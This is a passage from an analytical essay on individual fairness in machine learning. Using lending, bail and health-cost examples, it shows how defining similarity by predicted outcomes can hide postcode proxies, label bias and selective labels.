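In *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) penalise only the variation in average predictions across values of a protected attribute, regardless of people's labels. Berk and colleagues had noted that giving every pair the same weight in their group penalty would do this for two groups. The new method also works with neural networks and continuous protected attributes. On Communities and Crime, it uses ten demographic measures at once, whereas the 2017 study divided the communities into two groups. Because it compares only averages, it doesn't penalise a model for distinguishing between people with the same protected attributes. Like statistical parity, it allows equally risky people to get very different scores.

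Most recent penalties for individual fairness define similarity without using the label. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, describes the typical form as a penalty on differences in predictions between people who are close under a metric chosen in advance for the task. Zhao and Ng use features to find each person's neighbours. Their penalty is the average squared difference between each person's prediction and a weighted average of the neighbours' predictions, in which closer neighbours count more. It covers yes/no outcomes, numerical outcomes and the time until an event.

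On Adult, they compared their penalty with one that penalises each pair of neighbours separately, and with two earlier adversarial training methods, SenSR and SenSeI. The last two columns show the share of people whose predicted probability differed from their neighbours' average by more than a given tolerance.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Above 0.005 | Above 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% | 67.4% |
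| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% | 48.1% |
| Penalty on each pair of neighbours | 73.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Penalty on the neighbours' average | 73.7% | 18.1% | 32.6% |

The improvement over the pairwise penalty is slight, and the test uses the same kind of comparison that the new method was designed to improve. Zhao and Ng also checked the gaps between individual neighbours, which shrank as they increased the penalty. But their penalty does not guarantee this, because gaps above and below a person's score can cancel. A person who scores 0.5 and has two equally close neighbours scoring 0.2 and 0.8 matches their average, so there is no penalty. Someone with no neighbours within the chosen distance has no penalty either, so people with unusual records may get no protection.

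## What outcome distance ignores about people

Outcome distance leaves things out even when a lender has recorded every repayment and default correctly. Take four loan applicants and a model's predictions for them:

| Applicant | Income | Debts | Payment record | Postcode | Predicted chance of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $50,000 | $10,000 | 5 years, 1 missed payment | Hillside | 0.80 |
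| Q | $50,000 | $10,000 | 5 years, 1 missed payment | Riverside | 0.60 |
| R | $120,000 | None | None | Hillside | 0.70 |
| S | $30,000 | $2,000 | 12 years, no missed payments | Hillside | 0.70 |

Applicants P and Q differ only in where they live. A feature metric that gives postcode a weight of 0 puts them at distance 0, so the lender must give them the same chance of a loan. Their outcome distance is 0.20, so under that metric their chances may differ by up to 20 percentage points. R and S have little in common, and a feature metric that counted income and payment history would put them far apart. But their outcome distance is 0, so the lender must give them the same chance despite those differences.

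### Where Q lives

The gap between P and Q may reflect a real difference in how often people with Q's finances repay in Riverside, perhaps because one unstable employer provides most of the jobs. If risk is the only relevant ground for a decision, outcome distance ignores nothing that matters. But many people would deny that the neighbours' defaults are a good reason to refuse Q.

Postcodes are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) describes how, in 1935, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, a US government agency, looked at more than 200 cities and drew "residential security maps" showing how safe each area was for property investment. The areas marked "Type D" did contain many dilapidated buildings, which are a fair concern for a mortgage lender. But data about a whole area mix the state of the buildings with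 the race of the residents, and the two are difficult to separate afterwards.

One compromise is to predict the outcome from uncontroversial features only. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) uses a basic model, such as a logistic regression, to compute a "fair-risk score" from these features, then matches people across groups by nearest score. The idea came from the Apple Card controversy, in which spouses with identical assets and similar credit scores allegedly received vastly different treatment. Assets and credit scores would be the fair features there. If the lender's fair features are income, debts and payment record, P and Q get the same fair-risk score and their distance falls to 0.

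The compromise protects Q, but it requires someone to choose the fair features, and outcome distance was appealing largely because it avoided that choice. The choice can also be abused. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that an insurer could easily calculate risks from some features and use others to decide which clients to compare. A fair-risk score also doesn't help R and S, since two very different people can still get the same score.

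### What the lender knows about R and S

S's twelve years of payments leave little room for doubt. Suppose people like S have repayment chances between 0.68 and 0.72. People like R are harder to judge: half have a chance of 0.90 and half a chance of 0.50, and the lender can't yet tell which half R belongs to. If the lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default, a loan to someone with repayment chance p is worth

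p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2,

which is 0.10 for both R and S.

Suppose R's rent and utility bills would show which half R belongs to. The lender would then lend only if R's chance was 0.90, for an expected gain of ½ × 0.70 = 0.35. Seeing the bills is therefore worth up to 0.25. S's bills are worth nothing to the lender, because it would make the loan whether S's chance was 0.68 or 0.72. A sensible lender would approve S and ask R for more information. A lender using outcome distance can't do this, because two people at distance 0 must have the same chance of every decision, including a request for more documents.

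Corbett-Davies and colleagues generally favour treating similarly risky people similarly, but they allow for an exception when uncertainty differs between people or groups. A decision-maker who dislikes uncertainty may prefer a lower but safer payoff, so departing from a single threshold may be reasonable in such cases.

Uncertainty like R's is also more common in some groups than in others. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that lenders in the American mortgage market are less certain about the default risk of applicants from traditionally underserved groups. In its model of the market, making credit scores equally precise for everyone cut the disparities in loan approval by about half. Because the uncertainty is unevenly spread, letting lenders treat R differently is riskier. A lender could ask R for more information, which might show that R is a good borrower, but it could also cite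 the missing record as a reason to refuse the loan. Asking is much easier to defend than refusing, because it reduces the lender's uncertainty.

### Which error costs what

Let d* be the right distance for the decision, whatever it is, and let d be outcome distance. Suppose d never exceeds d* by more than ε. For any decision rule M that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under d,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) ≤ d*(x, y) + ε.

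The gap in treatment therefore exceeds the correct limit by at most ε, however far d falls below d*. Ilvento's submetrics rely on the same one-sided bound.

If the distance between P and Q should be 0, outcome distance overstates it by 0.20, which allows a lender to approve Q up to 20 percentage points less often than P. The lender might multiply all distances by 5 to make the condition less strict, but this would increase the error to 1. The lender could then approve P every time and Q never.

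Ilvento suggests judging a metric's errors by how much an adversary could "get away with". A few large errors scattered among many accurate distances are hard to exploit, because the accurate distances still limit how differently each person can be treated from similar people. Small errors are more dangerous when they all increase one group's distance from everyone else. Errors due to postcode are dangerous in this way because they move every resident of an area in the same direction.

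An obvious repair is to subtract ε from every distance and replace negative results with 0. Ilvento notes that this makes the metric safe, but here it is very restrictive. With ε = 0.20, any two applicants whose scores are within 0.20 of each other must have equal chances. If the scores run from 0.30 to 0.95 without a gap wider than 0.20, each applicant must have the same chance as the next, so everyone must have the same chance.

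Understated distances reduce the lender's accuracy or flexibility. Suppose two applicants have repayment chances of 0.90 and 0.50, but a crude model gives both a score of 0.70. At distance 0, the lender must treat them alike, and lending to both is worth 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. At their true distance of 0.40, the lender could approve the better applicant every time and the other 60% of the time, which is worth 0.40. With R and S, the lender loses flexibility instead, because it can't act on a difference the prediction leaves out.

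Applicants can also lose when a metric understates the distance between them. S may reasonably think that twelve years of payments deserve some recognition. Ilvento gives the example of taxation. Most people would object to a system that taxed the richest and the poorest at one rate and the middle class at another, partly because it treats very different people alike. The Lipschitz condition never requires different treatment, so treating very different people alike doesn't violate it under any metric.

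Replacing several features with a single score inevitably distorts some distances between people, because it places everyone on a line. Suppose three applicants each differ from the other two in a separate way, and the right distance between any two of them is 0.30. Three points on a line cannot all be 0.30 apart. The closest fit has distances of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40, which understates two distances and overstates the third, no matter how accurate the predictions are.

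### Redlining with a calibrated score

Kleinberg and colleagues call a score calibrated only if it matches the actual frequency of the outcome in each group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues ask only that people with the same score have the outcome equally often whatever their group:

P(repays | score, group) = P(repays | score).

This looser version is very weak. As they observe, 1 − r(x), which ranks everyone in exactly the wrong order, satisfies it. Even the stricter version allows a lender to redline.

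In a hypothetical city with two neighbourhoods, loan applicants with a good payment record repay 95% of the time and those with a poor record 45% of the time, regardless of race or address.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Share with a good record, in both racial groups | 80% | 40% |
| Repayment rate, in both racial groups | 85% | 65% |

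A bank ignores payment records and scores everyone by neighbourhood, 0.85 in North and 0.65 in South. The score is calibrated in the strict sense, because among both white and Black applicants, 85% of those who score 0.85 repay, as do 65% of those who score 0.65. The bank approves everyone above 0.75. The next table compares this policy with one that applies the same cut-off to an also calibrated score based on payment records.

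| | Neighbourhood score | Payment-record score |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 80% | 72% |
| Black applicants approved | 20% | 48% |
| White applicants with good records refused | 11% | 0% |
| Black applicants with good records refused | 67% | 0% |
| Loans made | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Defaults | 150 | 60 |

Using the neighbourhood score, the bank turns away two-thirds of the creditworthy Black applicants. It also earns less, because it makes fewer loans and suffers more defaults. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give a similar example with zip codes and compare it to historical redlining, in which lenders gave up profit to avoid minority borrowers.

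A fairness check that uses the bank's scores as the distance would not catch this. Applicants in North and South are 0.20 apart, and with all distances multiplied by 5, the Lipschitz condition allows the bank to approve everyone in North and nobody in South. Under a feature metric based on payment records, the same policy fails because applicants with equally good records get opposite decisions. Dwork and colleagues list redlining among the practices that their condition prevents, but it does so only if the metric doesn't let an address stand in for race.

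Ignoring information can also favour a group. In an example from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a decision-maker labels them all average risk. Black defendants with the same label also reoffend 20% of the time, so the label is calibrated. A court that detains only people labelled high risk will release every white defendant, including the most dangerous. The paper adds that there is no evidence that organisations deliberately omit relevant information when they build risk scores.

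Broad categories can also hide a double standard. Suppose a court detains people it labels high risk, and it sets the threshold at 0.50 for one group and 0.40 for another. If the people above each threshold have an average risk of 0.60, those labeled high risk have the same average risk in both groups, but a person with a risk of 0.45 is detained only if they belong to the second group.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a calibrated score may carry little information about individuals. Using the Broward County records, they merged low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger subgroups and gave each person the subgroup's average, which keeps scores calibrated. With the original scores, a randomly chosen reoffender ranked above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time. Once merging had lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white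 defendants, this happened only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores.

A lender can cause similar harm unintentionally by using too few features. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) built a lending score from American data on total assets, total debt and monthly income, without using education. The score still approved a larger share of highly educated people than of less educated people, both among those who would repay and among those who would not. The bank in the example above produces the same pattern by race. According to the paper, such a difference is not necessarily unfair, since the score may reflect real differences in ability to repay.

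Better information about individuals would remedy coarse scores and help creditworthy people in South. It would not help Q, because the lender already knows Q's income, debts and payment record, and the postcode makes its prediction more accurate.

### How large a gap between groups the condition allows

Errors in individual distances can add up to a large difference between groups. Dwork and colleagues proved how large it can get, using a quantity called the Earthmover distance. Picture group A's members as heaps of earth, piled up according to their position under the metric. The task is to move the earth until the heaps match group B's, and moving a share of the group costs that share times the distance. The Earthmover distance is the cost of the cheapest way to do it:

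d_EM(A, B) = min Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the share moved from position x to position y. The theorem covers any metric d under which no two people are more than 1 apart, with treatment measured by statistical distance. It states that the largest gap in approval rates the Lipschitz condition allows between A and B is exactly d_EM(A, B).

Each move pairs some members of A with some members of B, and the condition limits the difference in approval probability within each pair to the distance between them. The gap between the groups' approval rates is the average of these differences, so it can't exceed the average distance between paired people. This holds for every way of pairing people, including the one with the smallest average distance.

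Dwork and colleagues use the duality of linear programs to show that some rule reaches the limit. Finding the rule with the largest gap and finding the set of moves with the smallest total distance are dual problems, so the largest gap equals the smallest total distance. Because distances are required to stay below 1, the rule's approval probabilities fit between 0 and 1. For the stricter ratio version of D, they could prove only that the gap is no larger than the Earthmover distance.

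The theorem applies to risk distance as well. In this example, half of group A has a 0.2 risk of default, and the other half has a 0.6 risk, as does everyone in group B. Matching A to B requires moving only the lower-risk half of A, by 0.4, so the Earthmover distance is ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. A lender that approves each person with probability 1 minus their risk approves 60% of A and 40% of B, which is the largest gap the theorem allows. If the lender multiplies distances by 2.5, it may approve everyone at 0.2 risk and nobody at 0.6, which gives approval rates of 50% in A and 0% in B.

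Suppose all these people have the same income, debts and payment record, but the safer half of A lives in Hillside and everyone else lives in Riverside. Under a feature metric that ignores postcode, the Earthmover distance between the two groups is 0, so their approval rates must be equal whatever multiplier the lender uses. Outcome distance instead allows the approval rates to differ because of where people live.

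### Adjusting the metric for disadvantaged groups

When two groups are far apart under the metric, Dwork and colleagues suggest that it may be right to change the metric. They cite one rationale for affirmative action, that a measured difference may reflect unequal access to resources, so the strongest members of a disadvantaged group are better compared with the strongest members of the other group than with people who have the same raw scores. They propose looking for a new metric that is as close as possible to the old one but has a small Earthmover distance between the groups.

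The same features can also mean different things in different groups. In another of their examples, one group's culture steers its most talented students into science and engineering, and the other's steers them into finance. An employer that looks for talent by recruiting economics students will pick the wrong people from the first group because it ignores group membership.

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, develops the case for adjustment in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*. A college that blames adversity for one group's lower test scores can add points to them, as one of Fleisher's two universities did. In lending, women might default more often because more of them are single parents with unpredictable expenses. A bank that considers this unjust could adjust those features before comparing women with men. But if the bank believes the difference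 comes from personal choices, it should leave the metric unchanged.

For Binns, the real disagreement is about what caused the disparity, and each view can be expressed as an individual or a group fairness measure. People who blame unjust structures can choose an adjusted metric or statistical parity, while people who blame personal choices can choose an unadjusted metric or equal calibration. Binns argues that a man who loses a loan to a woman with a weaker record can't object to the adjusted metric unless he disputes the assumption that unjust structures caused the disparity.

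A fixed adjustment works well only when the two groups' distributions have the same shape. In this example, group A is as before, with half its members at a risk of 0.2 and half at 0.6, and the adjustment subtracts 0.2 from the risk of everyone in group B before people are compared.

| Group B's risks | Largest permitted gap before | Largest permitted gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.4, half at 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
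| Everyone at 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the adjustment equalises the averages but leaves everyone in B 0.2 away from everyone in A. No other change to the distances between the groups could bring the average distance below 0.2, because the two halves of A are 0.4 apart and, by the triangle inequality, their distances to any member of B must add up to at least 0.4. To match some members of B with the safer half of A, the lender would have to tell members of B apart, but the outcome distance between them is zero. Ranking people within their own group wouldn't help, because all members of B would tie.

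Another method from Dwork and colleagues works even here. It keeps the metric and requires statistical parity, but enforces the Lipschitz condition only within each group. Each member of B gets the average treatment of a mixture of people from A, chosen to be as close as possible. If the lender approves A's safer half 80% of the time and its riskier half 40% of the time, everyone in B gets a 60% chance, so both groups have an approval rate of 60%. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average breach of the condition between the groups is no larger than the average distance between people and their mixtures, which is 0.2 here.

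That breach affects individuals, since a member of A with a 0.6 risk has a 40% chance of a loan, while a member of B with the same risk has a 60% chance. Binns's reply to the disappointed man is weaker here because the assumption about unjust structures concerns averages. The applicant from A may accept that members of B generally face more hardship and still point out that he has faced as much as anyone in B. Adjusting for each person's own circumstances avoids this objection, as in Binns's example of an applicant who took an exam in a second language and matched a native speaker's score.

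Both kinds of adjustment face two further objections. A default also harms the borrower, so a more generous standard can hurt some of the people it is meant to help. Someone must also decide how much of a disparity is unjust. Binns acknowledges that agreeing on this is politically difficult and that people may rightly question a lender's authority to decide it.

Crude adjustments can also create new inconsistencies within a group. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examined a standard method for equalising error rates across racial groups. It gives each group its own pair of credit-score cut-offs, with a fixed chance of approval between them. In their example, white applicants with scores of 49.5 and 25 have the same 50% chance of a loan, although the second is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no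 chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the applicant with 25. Some Black applicants have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant gets.

Small and colleagues replace the steps with smooth curves of limited slope, and they report that this keeps the error rates equal without losing accuracy. They assume the features are unavailable, so they judge similarity within a group by the score alone, and they never count people from different groups as similar. The curves therefore remove the jumps between neighbouring scores but don't help with pairs like R and S.

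Recent surveys agree that individual fairness is not enough by itself. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* warns that enforcing it without looking at group results could worsen existing disparities. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, the 2026 review, concludes that neither kind of fairness is sufficient alone and that the two are incompatible except in trivial cases. Its example is a model whose predictions differ between groups. Making the predictions independent of group membership requires adjusting them differently for each group, so two people in different groups with identical features and identical original predictions end up with different results. The distance between these two people is 0, so the different results violate the Lipschitz condition for any constant.

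The argument is correct for a metric that ignores group membership, provided that the adjustment doesn't give everyone the same prediction. It doesn't apply to an adjusted metric, under which people from different groups with the same raw score may be some distance apart. The review acknowledges this dissent, citing Binns, and also mentions researchers who think some of the apparent trade-offs come from biased data.

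Evidence on methods that combine the two kinds of fairness is still limited. According to the review, most tests use the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets, only 56% of the methods have public code, and there is little guidance on how much weight to give each kind of fairness. Most of the methods also require every person's protected attributes during training, and lenders and other institutions rarely have complete records of them.

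## When the recorded outcome is itself wrong

A court deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial wants to know whether that person would commit a crime if free, but its records show arrests. Police miss many crimes and sometimes arrest innocent people, so an arrest record is only a stand-in for behaviour. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use the term label bias for systematic error of this kind in a recorded outcome. Outcome distance has the same error, because it is calculated from the recorded outcome or from a model trained to predict it.

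### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups, A and B, commit a crime within two years. Police arrest 50% of the offenders in group A, 80% of those in group B, and no one else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who offend | 30% | 30% |
| Offenders whom police arrest | 50% | 80% |
| People with a recorded arrest | 15% | 24% |

A model trained on these records that can tell the groups apart, perhaps by address, scores members of A at 0.15 and members of B at 0.24. The outcome distance between the groups is 0.09, although their true risks are equal. If the court multiplies all distances by 5, the Lipschitz condition allows it to detain members of B up to 45 percentage points more often. Checking the scores against arrest records would not reveal the problem, because the scores match each group's arrest rate.

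The same error can hide a real difference. Someone in A with a 0.48 risk of offending and someone in B with a 0.30 risk both have a 0.24 chance of arrest. Their outcome distance is 0, so the court must treat them alike.

If police caught 65% of offenders in both groups, every distance between true risks would shrink by the same proportion, and multiplying by a constant would restore it. If the catch rates differ, no constant works, because the only one that turns 0.09 into 0 also turns every other distance into 0. More records would average out the luck in individual labels but leave the gap between 15% and 24%.

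More information can even make the model rank people the wrong way round. Suppose people who offended in the last two years have a 65% risk of offending in the next two, and everyone else has a 15% risk, which keeps the overall rate at 30%. We then compare only people with no recorded arrest.

| People with no recorded arrest | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offended in the last two years | 18% | 8% |
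| Will offend in the next two | 24% | 19% |
| Will have an arrest in the next two | 12% | 15% |

Police missed more offenders in A, so a clean record is weaker evidence of good behaviour there. A model that uses both the record and the group gives members of B the higher score, although they are less likely to offend. If the groups are the same size, a model that ignores group membership scores them all at 0.13, which is also wrong but doesn't reverse the order.

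Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If, among people who are alike in every other feature, one more feature is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other, leaving it out of a linear model improves predictions of the true outcome. They also examined 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. Nobody has records of who really reoffended, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions. Using the location of the arrest made predictions worse if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The right choice of features therefore depends on how true reoffending varies with location, which the arrest data don't show.

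Evidence about that fact has to come from outside police records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Other researchers estimated speeding from mobile phone movements and found that police issued tickets at different rates in neighbourhoods with the same amount of speeding.

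With good estimates of this kind, a court could divide 0.15 by 0.5 and 0.24 by 0.8 and recover the true risk of 0.30 for both groups. But if it believed that police caught 60% of offenders in A instead of 50%, it would estimate A's risk at 0.25, and a false distance of 0.05 would remain.

### Qualities, observations and decisions

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe such errors using three "spaces", each with its own distances between people. The construct space contains the qualities that should matter, such as intelligence or knowledge of a job. The observed space contains measured proxies for them, such as an IQ score or years of experience. The decision space contains the decisions or predictions. An algorithm has access only to the observed space, but their definition of fairness requires similar decisions for people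 who are close in the construct space.

"On the (im)possibility of fairness" places the metric of Dwork and colleagues in the construct space, the space of the true qualities behind the measurements. Nobody can then know the metric without knowing how the measurements relate to those qualities. One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that measurement changes the distance between any two people by at most a small amount δ. If the decision rule then changes distances by at most δ′, the gap between two people's decisions exceeds their true distance by at most δ + δ′. With δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.02, people who are truly 0.05 apart get decisions at most 0.08 apart.

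The guarantee fails under structural bias, which Friedler and colleagues define as measurement that distorts distances between groups more than distances within them. They conclude that no decision rule can then guarantee fairness. In the arrest example, 15% of A and 24% of B are arrested. Those rates fit a city where 30% of each group offends but police catch a larger share of B's offenders, which makes the gap of 0.09 entirely false. They fit equally well a city where police catch 80% of offenders in each group, and where 19% of A and 30% of B offend, which makes the gap slightly too small. A court with only arrest records can't tell which city it is in.

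People who suspect structural bias often assume instead that "we're all equal", meaning that the groups hardly differ in the qualities that matter. Friedler and colleagues let this mean either that the groups really are alike or that the decision should ignore differences caused by circumstances such as a bad local school. They prove that, under either reading, treating the groups alike on the whole avoids discrimination. Equal detention rates would be right in the city where both groups offend equally often, but in the other city they would mean detaining some members of A while releasing riskier members of B.

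Friedler and colleagues therefore ask designers to state which assumption they rely on. Their impossibility result applies to a designer who knows nothing about the measurement error, and they make an exception for cases where the relation between qualities and measurements is known. A survey of offending gives partial knowledge of that relation.

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, doubt that the construct space is useful, because the distances in it are unknowable and decision-makers may not want an abstract standard such as creditworthiness when they have a specific one such as loan default. The second objection is fair for lending, since a lender's income depends on repayment, but it is weak for courts. A court may detain someone to prevent crime, but not to prevent arrests, and an unrecorded crime does as much harm as one that leads to a conviction.

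### Similarity and quality as things to measure

*Measurement and Fairness* approaches the same problem with methods from the social sciences, where researchers routinely study things they can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. They choose a measurement, then test whether the measurement is reliable (repeating it gives similar results) and valid (it captures what it is meant to capture).

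Teacher ratings show how a recorded outcome can be unstable and conflict with other evidence. Many American school districts rate teachers by changes in their students' test scores. One such rating system gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years of experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. An outcome distance based on these ratings would place Clifford 90 points from where he was a year earlier. Another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, got a low rating despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents. The same distance would place her near weak teachers, even though her reviews resemble those of strong ones.

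Agreement between two measurements is reassuring only if they don't share a flaw. COMPAS counts a person as reoffending if police arrest them again within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but a court could learn nothing from that agreement about the crimes that police miss.

People disagree about quality as much as they do about similarity, and the paper criticises Joseph and colleagues for assuming that an applicant's true quality can be accurately determined from their features. The criticism applies to outcome distance generally, because choosing an outcome means choosing one idea of quality. This choice is easy to overlook when the data already contain a column with a suitable name.

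### When cost stood in for need

The best-documented case comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the scores that one widely used product gave patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later costs and medical records. It compares 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

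The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year, on the reasoning that sicker people need more care and so cost more. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme and referred the others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. But at the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings confirmed the pattern. Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same scores.

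Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

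Here, an outcome distance based on cost wrongly treats a Black patient with five conditions as similar to a white patient with four. It also treats two equally ill patients as different because doctors spent less on one of them.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The widely quoted 46.5% is a benchmark rather than a forecast, because the simulation used patients' actual later health, which would not have been available to any model in advance.

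A more realistic test was to train three new models in the same way, each with a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label used in training | Black patients | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
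| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, while that group's share of costs and illness changed much less. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could have defended any of the three labels.

### What happened after 2019

The company behind the software, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company, unpaid, on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to build the improvement into a later version.

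Optum disputed the conclusion. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) quotes a company statement that called it "misleading", because hospitals were meant to consider the cost model alongside other information, above all "the doctor's expertise". The company later told the magazine Undark that one health system had used the tool incorrectly, and that the tool was not meant to help doctors make care decisions at all. The two replies are hard to reconcile. The enrolment data also give little support to the appeal to doctors' expertise. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

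Later researchers looked for ways to reduce the bias when cost is the only label available. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the data that the original researchers had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. One model used all 150 predictors, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. The larger model also used past spending, which helped to predict future spending but was a poor guide to illness.

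Researchers still disagree about whether ordinary checks would have caught the error. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a good measure of how much care people use. "Measurement and Fairness" uses the same case as an example of validity tests working, because people with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy. Both can be right. Cost is a valid measure of use but a bad measure of need, so a test helps only if someone has first written down what the score is for. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) proposes making this a formal step before deployment, in which developers and hospitals ask what the predicted quantity measures "and for whom", subject to independent audit.

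### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Even a perfectly accurate repayment label exists only for people who got a loan. Because of this problem, called selective labels, the outcome distance between rejected applicants has to be extrapolated from data on borrowers.

Suppose a lender has approved only people with zero or one missed payment, and that 5% of those with zero and 10% of those with one defaulted. A straight line and a logistic regression both fit these default rates perfectly.

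| Missed payments | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default risk, straight line | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Default risk, logistic regression | 5% | 10% | 33% | 69% |

An applicant with three missed payments and one with five are 0.10 apart under the straight line and 0.36 apart under the logistic regression. The lender refuses both, so it never gets the repayment data that would show which model is more accurate.

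Labels can mislead even when the lender has approved some people with the same recorded features. Imagine 1,000 applicants without a credit history. A loan officer meets them all and approves the 200 with the steadiest jobs, but doesn't record the jobs. Of these 200, 10% default, while 30% of the other 800 would have defaulted. The true risk for the whole class is 26%, but a model trained on the records estimates it at 10%. The model then places the next applicant without a credit history at distance 0 from people whose risk really is 10%. A hostile officer who approves the worst applicants from a group produces the opposite error, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy of Dwork and colleagues.

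A similar problem may affect an American Heart Association score that predicts whether patients with heart failure will die in hospital. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, explain that its developers used records of admitted patients, among whom Black patients died less often than expected. One possible reason is that patients who had already seen a cardiologist were more likely to get specialist care, and access to cardiologists differed by race. The Black patients who were admitted may therefore have been unusually healthy. Coots and colleagues warn that the score might underestimate the risk for Black patients at hospitals that serve poorer communities, but add that other patients may truly have been at higher risk in the original setting.

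Corbett-Davies and colleagues define the target in bail decisions as whether a defendant would commit a violent crime if released. That is the right question for every defendant, but the answer can't be observed for those kept in jail. The surest remedy is to approve, at random, a few people whom the usual rule would refuse. The randomised decisions that the Lipschitz condition encourages do this as a by-product, because they give even risky applicants some chance of a loan. A lender can accept the extra defaults in exchange for the information, but it is much harder to justify releasing dangerous defendants for the same purpose.

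### Whether features escape these faults

A feature metric has a clear advantage when labels are selective. Rejected applicants still have incomes and payment histories, so an arbiter can compare two of them without knowing whether either would have repaid. The advantage disappears if the metric is learned from outcomes.

Features can be mismeasured as easily as labels. A person who has committed three crimes has 1.5 arrests on average in group A and 2.4 in group B, so a metric that counts past arrests separates people who have committed the same number of crimes. Friedler and colleagues mention evidence that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on comparing applicants by their scores. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) reports that pulse oximeters,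 which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, vary in accuracy with skin characteristics and so produce racially biased readings.

Medical diagnoses can miss illness in patients who rarely or never see a doctor, even though they look more objective than costs. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025), a study of payments in the American public insurance scheme for older people, warns that if doctors miss more illness in minority groups, measures based on diagnoses will understate those patients' needs. The count of chronic conditions in the health-cost study could have the same problem, so the true gap at equal scores may have been larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8.

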